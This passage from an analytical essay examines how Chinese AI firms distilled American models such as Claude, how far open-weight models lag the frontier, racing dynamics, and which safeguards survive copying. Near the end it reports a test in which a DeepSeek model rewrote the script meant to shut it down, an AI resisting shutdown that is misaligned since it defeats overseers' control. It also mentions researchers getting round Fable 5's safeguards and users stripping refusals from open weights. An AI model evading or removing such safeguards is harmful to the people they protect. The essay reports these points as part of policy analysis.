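| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's two figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Even without the June figure, the September counts total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. In the September report, Anthropic also reported that SenseTime and MiniMax bought or harvested other people's conversations with Claude, but it gave no totals for them.

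Lambert worked out what the February figures might amount to as training data. He considered only Moonshot and MiniMax, which had about 16.4 million exchanges between them, and assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

He rounded this to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 was 20 billion tokens, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that ten times as much would have been very reasonable. The two companies had therefore collected enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert thought that was only enough for a small experiment and expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

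He may have dismissed DeepSeek's data too quickly. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the Qwen models took around 4 billion tokens, not much more than DeepSeek's data, and s1 needed only a thousand traces. A small set of good examples can change a model a great deal if it supplies something the model lacks. The better reason to doubt that DeepSeek gained much is that some of its exchanges asked Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, which would not have taught a model to reason.

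By July, DeepSeek was no longer experimenting on a small scale. Its 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times its February total. On Lambert's assumption about tokens per exchange, they would amount to 120 to 300 billion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion, more than Meta used to train the smallest LLaMA from scratch.

These totals probably overstate the amount of training data. An agent working on a long task usually resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the same tokens are counted many times. Companies also use models like Claude to sort and clean data they already have. Lambert describes this as using many tokens to obtain a few good ones and thinks it accounts for most distillation. For example, Anthropic says most of Zhipu's exchanges over ten days in June went into cleaning reasoning traces that Zhipu had already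 taken from Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, which served customers as well as producing data.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says its own research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that the gains can spread to fields the data barely cover. It gives no scores for these claims. Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges, and their number shows that the companies thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to collect. But its traffic records don't measure how much the answers improved Qwen or Kimi.

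### The "critical core" claim

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave little reasoning for calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. They concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation could not be a mere supplement. They did not compare a model trained with American data to one trained without it, or estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

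The scale the agencies describe is not decisive either. The advisory refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", while Olmo 3's fine-tuning data alone came to 20 billion tokens. Anthropic's counts from the same month are stronger evidence of volume than the advisory's wording.

The most specific part of the advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

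| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | unclear |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025 if this means GPT-4.1 nano | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no |
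| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no |

The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until the end of that year, so the last of these could have been distilled from every model on the list. But the list cannot be right as written, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended.

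The advisory's list also omits the most important suspected source, o1, the reasoning model that R1 set out to match. OpenAI originally accused DeepSeek of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning traces. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have supplied ordinary answers for V3's post-training, but they were not reasoning models. The advisory therefore adds almost nothing to what OpenAI had already alleged about the original R1, the model that did the most to start the argument about Chinese copying.

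Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use. Training on its output does not require fraudulent accounts and is hard to call extraction.

Despite these mistakes, Anthropic's records support the central allegation that Chinese companies have collected American models' answers on a huge scale, and the agencies may have intelligence they did not publish. But their published evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that distillation is a large and regular part of how these companies train their models. Whether it is the core depends on how well the companies would do without it.

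### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. According to The Information, it topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. On 22 July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered an explanation, alleging that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

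Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the charge sarcastically, writing that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The security agencies nonetheless repeated the charge in September, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

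Xian's dates leave out Anthropic's first release of Fable 5, on 9 June. The US government then imposed temporary export controls on the model after researchers at Amazon found a way round its safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restriction to 12 June, so Moonshot could have used Fable for about three days in June and two weeks in July.

His joke also answers a claim that the case for copying doesn't depend on. Moonshot certainly didn't train K3's base model in a fortnight, but copying happens during post-training, which can be quick. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Fine-tuning on the model's responses can take hours or days.

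Lambert's objection is stronger. He wrote on his natolambert blog that, given the timing, Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher model. He argues that a rival's answers help mainly at the start of post-training. If so, Fable came too late, because most of K3's post-training should have been over by July. Moonshot might still have added some Fable data in a final round of fine-tuning, but that probably wouldn't account for most of K3's ability.

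Anthropic's own report does little to support the agencies. It covers the period up to August and says that only one of its misuse cases involved a model of Fable's class. It mentions Fable in only one distillation case, Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because the safeguards spoiled its results. The report describes ten days of Moonshot's traffic, in which the vast majority of requests went to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The agencies may know of Fable data that reached Moonshot by another route, such as a reseller that kept copies of its customers' conversations. If so, they have not said how much there was or when Moonshot got it.

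Opus is a more plausible teacher for K3 than Fable. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February and over 23 million more between May and July, though some of those came too late to be used in training K3. So Kratsios may be right that Moonshot relied on Claude, even if he is wrong about Fable.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson. He told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. K3's win over Fable on one leaderboard is weak evidence for his claim, because a student model can surpass its teacher. K3's size is better evidence. K3 was much larger than its predecessors, and a preliminary, unofficial calculation of its score on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so a sudden new source of help isn't needed to explain its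 overall ability. But copying may have contributed a good deal to the trend itself, so K3's place on it doesn't show how much of the model came from Claude.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent measurement of the lag comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, used a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. For each major open-weight model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day on which any publicly available closed model had scored at least as well:

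lag at release = date of the open weights − date a closed model first reached that score

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of July 2024, was 71 days behind closed models when it came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Fable 5 came out only in June, so an earlier closed model had already reached K3's score on this index.

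Raschka also measured the lag on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Each lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

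The method counts only closed models that the public could use. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The lag behind the leading developers' best models may therefore be longer than the method estimates.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index handles the choice of tests differently. Many benchmarks are too easy or too hard to separate current models, and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI therefore estimates one ability for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, from all the scores it has:

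expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. This puts models tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as models tested only on easy ones. The average lag of four months in early 2026 comes from this index, and Epoch AI describes the lag as roughly constant over time. An average over several months is longer than a lag measured on the day a strong open model comes out.

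Both indexes depend largely on published benchmarks, which developers can prepare for. Lambert, who is generally sympathetic to Chinese developers, wrote in Interconnects that their approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Tests that developers cannot see in advance should be more accurate. Results from those tests suggest a wider gap, but there are fewer of them and many concern hacking. K3.1 Pro, for example, matched a model about five months old on AISI's simulated networks, but one only two months old on the public index. The six-to-seven-month estimate for GLM-5.3 was also for hacking.

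Some of this difference may come from the skill being tested. Zhipu's trouble with Fable suggests that hacking is particularly hard to copy from Claude, because Claude's safeguards interfere with the answers. A follower could be two months behind in mathematics and six months behind in hacking without having gamed any test.

### Other explanations for a short lag

The length of a lag doesn't show whether the follower has to copy. A follower that had to copy each new model after its release would always be a few months behind, but so would one that had somewhat less computing power and worked everything out for itself.

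Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier, closer than R1 or K3, and nobody attributes that to an extraction campaign. Meta trained it on more than 16,000 of the best chips available, using roughly eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. By Meta's account, the post-training data came mainly from human annotators and Meta's own models. A company with enough computing power could evidently get within a few months of the leaders without copying a rival's answers.

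DeepSeek and Moonshot did not have Meta's resources, so their short lags need another explanation. Possible explanations include copying, better methods, published research, and chips the companies smuggled or rented abroad. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to the size of the computing gap, which it guesses has not changed much overall, but it has too little data on company budgets to test this properly.

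Moonshot's three-month lead over Amazon is harder to explain by computing power, since Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. Copying may be part of the explanation, because American companies are more careful about their rivals' terms of service. But Amazon rents most of its chips to customers, and its future doesn't depend on one open model as Moonshot's does. The two companies also differ in their staff, methods and time spent on models of this kind.

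To isolate the effect of copying, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without, and put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. The small experiments with Qwen come close to this, but none started from a model the size of K3. Observers can also track a follower's progress after a leader cuts off its access.

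## Whether copying changes the pace at the frontier

Copying could speed up followers without changing the leaders' pace. A follower has to reproduce an ability another model already has, while a leader has to work out how to create a new one, and the cost of these tasks can fall at different rates.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how quickly followers' computing needs fall. It used models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Earlier research found a factor of about 3 a year, but covered 2012 to 2023 and only the training of base models.

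At MIRI's rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in 7 to 10 months, instead of about 25 months at the older rate. MIRI also counted gains from post-training, so its figures include whatever followers gained from copying.

Those figures may be too high. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that the result depends on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a huge amount of computing to make up for weaker methods, so the next model to match them looked like a great advance in efficiency. Without those two models, the critic expects a rate close to the older estimate.

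Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks progress at the frontier instead. The top score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That was nine months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither R1 nor Kimi K3 could have started the speed-up. They could have helped sustain it by pushing leading developers to move faster, changing how much those developers earn from research, or giving them ideas to use.

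### A model of the race

The fear that close rivals make a developer careless has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They used these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
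- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s*, its capability minus its level of precaution, builds its AI first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. When µ is large, capability matters more than taking fewer precautions.

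If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the top team and the runner-up. Suppose the top team chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, and a win that risky is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the top team win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore stay out of the race as long as

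*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The top team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the difference in capability. If *e* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If Δ halves to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent.

Extra teams make a small gap more likely. Averaged over all possible values of Δ, the probability of disaster is

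1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1))

when µ is no larger than *e*. With both at 1, it is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. ChinaTalk's interview with Amodei gives a real number to try. He said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that R1 had added one in China. One more team would raise the probability from 75 to 80 percent if there were three before, and from 83 to 86 percent if there were five. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

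Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams and the same settings, the risk is then 50 percent instead of 67 percent.

### Applying the model to copying

*Racing to the Precipice* does not discuss copying, so what follows is an inference from it. If copying narrows the differences between teams, the top team takes fewer precautions. Open weights and public leaderboards also show teams how close their rivals are, which removes the protection that came from not knowing.

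In the racing model, the race has a single finish, which is the new ability, and the first team to reach it wins. A follower that makes all its progress by copying can take the leader's customers, but it cannot finish first, because it has nothing to copy until the leader has finished. Under this model, the leader therefore has a reason to cut its precautions only if the follower can use what it copied to make advances of its own, for example by putting a copied coding agent to work on research.

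The effect of copying also depends on who the runner-up is. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December. If the top two teams are both American companies, a Chinese company in fourth place can copy a great deal without changing Δ. But if the teams are countries, as in Amodei's greatest fear, China is the runner-up and copying narrows the gap directly.

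The release dates before K3 are consistent with a race among American companies. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 launched 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 37 days after its Fable 5, and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These three strong models came out within six weeks of each other, none of them in response to K3's release.

Chinese developers feel the pressure too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Liu expected AI to match his work within a year. He saw no point in holding DeepSeek back, because other companies' models would still improve and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He was responding to the existence of rivals, so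 his reasoning would have applied even if nobody copied anything.

Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to offer the best AI to everyone cheaply, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. In the racing model, this is enmity, which raises the risk regardless of the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology. The dispute over extraction campaigns has probably increased it.

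### Releases and prices after R1 and K3

If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meant what he wrote, R1 made the company hurry. A week after R1's release, he posted on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones, or whether any model would get less safety testing.

OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025. That date is poor evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's pace, because Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini was about two weeks away.

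The price of o3-mini is also weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to cheap competition, because prices had already been falling fast for years. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for its predecessor, o1-mini, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. But Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost about a tenth as much.

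R1's influence on OpenAI's openness is easier to trace. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's position on how much of its models' reasoning to show users. He also said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in its approach to open models. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, warned in the same session that showing all of the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation". OpenAI began showing a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning the following week, and in August it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. The Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI.

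These decisions gave followers more to learn from but did little to advance the frontier, since OpenAI was publishing reasoning and weights from models it already had.

Altman also said in that session that he expected OpenAI to keep producing better models but to have "less of a lead than we did in previous years". In the racing model, a leader starts to cut back on safety when its lead shrinks, but his remark does not show that OpenAI did so.

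K3's quickest effect was on politics. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that its release had packed a year of unresolved arguments about AI policy into one news cycle. In late September, two months after K3's weights became public, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and this cancellation set OpenAI back by between weeks and months. Competition from a close Chinese rival evidently did not stop OpenAI from holding back a model it thought unsafe, though a series of public incidents had already given the company other reasons to be careful.

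### What research earns

Copying also affects whether research is profitable. A company will fund a new model if it expects to earn enough more with it than it would by keeping its old one. Copying reduces earnings from the new model, which will soon face competition from copies, and from the old model, which already does. This makes research less attractive if the new model loses more earnings than the old one, and more attractive if it loses less.

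The following figures are invented to show how this can work:

| | Earnings with a new model | Earnings without one | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Copies arrive after several months | $7 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Copies arrive at once | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If the research costs $5 billion, it is worth doing only when copies take several months to arrive. A company that nobody copies can keep earning well from its old model, and one that rivals copy immediately can't recover the cost. Slow copying gives the company a stronger reason to do research, but it also cuts earnings from $10 billion to $7 billion, leaving the company less of its own money to pay for the work.

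Economists have seen a similar pattern in other industries. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that patenting by British companies rose as competition increased, then fell as it increased further. They attributed the rise to companies trying to get ahead of close rivals, and the fall to laggards who saw too little profit in catching up.

Yudkowsky's prediction that copying would ruin AI companies fits the last row of the table. Ben Thompson's view in Stratechery that the frontier developers "will be fine" fits the middle row. The middle row looks closer to the truth in 2026, because the lag is about three months and customers still pay for the best model. That could change if the lag became much shorter.

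Investors initially feared something like the last row. R1 wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares, by Gul's figure, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Amodei called Nvidia's fall "baffling" and argued that cheaper training makes companies spend more on it. If a new technique doubles the value of each dollar, a developer that had planned a $100 million training run usually spends that much or more on a better model rather than saving $50 million, because better models are worth so much.

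Spending kept rising. About a week after the fall in share prices, Alphabet announced plans to spend around $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. K3 also affected the market, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Yet three months later, in October 2026, the same four companies' spending plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, based on Fortune's figures.

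This rules out the simplest fear, that cheap copies would quickly scare investors away from the frontier, but it doesn't show that copying encouraged the spending. Companies order chips and start data centres long before they use them, so most of the 2026 total was probably settled before K3 appeared. Much of the money also pays for running models rather than developing them, and some of the computing goes to cloud customers who run Chinese open-weight models. If Amodei's argument is right, budgets would rise even if nobody copied anything. Spending might also have risen faster without R1 and K3, but no one can observe that case.

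### Ideas that flow back

Followers that publish their work also give the leaders something to copy. DeepSeek's V3, for example, used a technique called multi-head latent attention. As a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a long conversation, these can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's technique compresses them, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users.

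DeepSeek also pushed further with mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some of a model's parameters work on each token. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* links Chinese companies' heavy use of such methods to their shortage of chips. Amodei considered DeepSeek's innovations in both areas genuine and expected American developers to use any that were new to them in training runs costing billions of dollars. Epoch AI points out that the largest developers still follow the academic literature.

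DeepSeek itself developed multi-head latent attention and refined mixture-of-experts designs, so copying could have contributed to this work only indirectly. If distillation helps DeepSeek stay competitive and attract researchers, it also helps DeepSeek produce ideas that American companies can use.

Prominent American developers now also sell products based on the Chinese open models themselves, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Sequoia Capital cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1 percent of new fine-tuned and adapted open models in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Thinking Machines relied on Kimi data to start fine-tuning Inkling but trained the base model itself.

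This gives start-ups better products and lowers their costs. It does little to advance the frontier, because the Chinese models and most of the products are behind it.

Ideas could matter more, because better methods now account for most progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress.

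A rough calculation shows what a borrowed idea might be worth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Amodei says developers often find techniques that improve efficiency by about 1.2 times and sometimes find ones that double it. At the sixfold rate, the time that a technique worth a factor of *m* would save is

12 × ln *m* / ln 6 months

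which is about five weeks for a factor of 1.2 and 4.6 months for a factor of 2. The leader gains that time only if it would not have found the technique itself. If it would have found the same thing two months later, borrowing saves at most two months.

DeepSeek may well have given American developers a few gains of this size, but the leading companies also produce many of their own. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas, and the leading companies have far more of it. The pace at the frontier therefore probably depends mostly on their own work.

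Amodei's September essay attributes faster progress since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI helping to build its successors, which is also an internal cause. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, was more cautious. He said the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were not strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent.

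Outsiders have trouble judging whether copying changes the pace at the frontier, partly because the leaders withhold information that could help their rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings of METR, a nonprofit evaluator to which Anthropic gave unusual access. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may slow the frontier a little, since the leaders learn less from one another. It also leaves the public with less evidence about how fast AI is improving.

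### If the leaders slowed down

Followers' dependence on the leaders matters much more if the leaders might deliberately slow down. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wants companies to take the time to make their models safe and let outsiders check them, and he stressed that this "does not mean halting" training. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably, according to Karpf.

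*America First* points out that the case for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone, without China's agreement. Most discussion of that question starts from how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, object that today's lag depends on the Americans moving at full speed. They ask instead, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on its own chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They give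 distillation particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and it may be easier to reduce than the rest.

A toy model shows why the same lag can mean very different things. Measure ability in months of the leader's normal progress, so that the leader advances by 1 each month. The follower advances by *h* each month without copying, plus an amount proportional to the gap, because a leader that is further ahead has more worth copying:

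follower's monthly progress = *h* + *k* × gap

The gap settles at a steady size *G* when the follower moves as fast as the leader. This happens when *h* + *kG* = 1, so *k* = (1 − *h*)/*G*. If the leader then pauses completely while the follower goes on copying, the follower catches up after

*G* × ln(1/*h*) / (1 − *h*) months

If copying stops at the same moment as the leader, the follower has to cover the whole gap by itself, which takes *G*/*h* months. With a steady gap of four months, the results are:

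| Follower's own rate, *h* | Leader pauses, copying continues | Leader pauses, copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | caught after 4.2 months | caught after 4.4 months |
| 0.5 | caught after 5.5 months | caught after 8 months |
| 0.1 | caught after 10.2 months | caught after 40 months |

All three followers are four months behind before the pause, so no one can tell from the lag alone which row describes China. A crackdown on copying gives a paused leader less than one extra week if Chinese developers are nearly self-sufficient, but two and a half more years if they depend heavily on American models.

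Amodei is proposing a slower pace, not a pause. Suppose the leader continues at half its normal speed:

| Follower's own rate, *h* | Half speed, copying continues | Half speed, copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | caught after 8.9 months | caught after 10 months |
| 0.5 | gap shrinks towards zero | gap stays at 4 months |
| 0.1 | gap shrinks to 1.8 months | gap grows by 0.4 months each month |

A leader can stay at a reduced speed indefinitely without losing its lead if that speed is higher than *h*. Copying shrinks the lead but does not eliminate it. The United States could therefore keep its lead through a long slowdown if *h* is low, but only through a fairly short one if *h* is high.

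We can make a rough guess at *h* from Parrack's estimates. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one overall, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the 3.5-to-one advantage may make the American developer's research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If computing power alone set the follower's own speed, *h* would be 1/1.9, or about 0.5. This corresponds to the middle row, where stopping copying extends a pause from five and a half months to eight.

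The real figure could be lower, because Chinese researchers work with weaker models, or higher, because their companies may have better methods or more chips than Parrack assumes. Some American help would also continue during a pause. Smuggled chips keep working whether or not American models improve, so they belong in *h* in the toy model, even though tilmanr and Schaeffer classify them as derived from the United States. But Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, so China can build a competitive model without Nvidia hardware.

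Copying may also raise *h*. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools sped up engineering work 1.6 times but overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, since progress also depends on experiments, data and computing. If a copied coding agent sped up a follower's progress by 20 percent, the follower's *h* would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. It would then catch a paused leader after 5.1 months instead of 5.5, or after 6.7 months instead of 8 if further copying stopped. The effect will grow if AI takes over more of the research.

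The kind of limit leaders adopt also matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. In response, Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Followers copy mainly what a model learns in post-training, so leaders that limited only pretraining loss could keep producing new abilities worth copying.

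Parrack thinks that the United States has room to slow down because its computing advantage matters more than its lead of a few months. It could use some of that computing for safety and still do research as fast as China, or use it to run many more AI systems at the same level of ability. He also warns that the lead is largely an illusion if China can erase it by distilling models or stealing weights. He would use part of the time gained to improve the companies' security.

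If the leader slowed down but copying continued, it would not quickly become clear how dependent the followers are. In the toy model, after three months with the leader at half speed, the gap would be 2.6 months if *h* is 0.9, 2.7 if it is 0.5 and 2.9 if it is 0.1. These differences would be hard to detect with benchmarks. If copying had stopped as well, the gaps would be 2.8, 4 and 5.2 months, which are different enough to notice.

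## Which controls survive copying

A developer that sells access through an API keeps control of its own model even if rivals copy it. Anthropic can still refuse requests to Claude, close accounts and retire old versions after another company has trained on Claude's answers. But the people it turns away may be able to use the copy instead. Who controls that use depends on the safeguards the other company builds and on whether it publishes the copy's weights.

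### Six controls behind an API

The developer trains refusals into the model, while filters, such as Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons, run separately on the developer's servers. The developer also monitors for patterns across many requests, such as a user splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps. Account checks let the developer decide who can use the model. With staged release, a few trusted organisations get a new model first, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer can also correct or withdraw a model.

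| Control | After a rival trains on the model's answers | After the rival publishes the copy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The copy refuses whatever its training taught it to refuse | Users can remove the refusals |
| Filters | The rival has to build its own | Each user decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring | Only the rival can watch how people use the copy | Nobody can watch private use |
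| Account checks | The rival chooses its customers | Anyone can download the copy |
| Staged release | The rival sets its own schedule | Possible before publication, but not afterwards |
| Withdrawal | The rival can switch the copy off | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |

Distillation alone therefore gives the follower control of the copy. Someone who mainly fears terrorists may tolerate this if the follower guards it carefully. But careful guarding doesn't address Amodei's greater fear, because the Chinese government could still use a copy held by a Chinese company.

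Publishing the weights permanently ends most of these controls. AISI points out that a developer cannot monitor private copies or ban their users, and that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, usually at low cost.

A follower can still delay publishing its model's weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios. The delay lets the developer find and fix faults before anyone else has a copy.

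Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the provider's filters, and those filters can make a large difference to how it behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model could rewrite the script that was meant to shut it down. The model tried to do so 12 percent of the time with the provider's filters running and 40 percent of the time without them.

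### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

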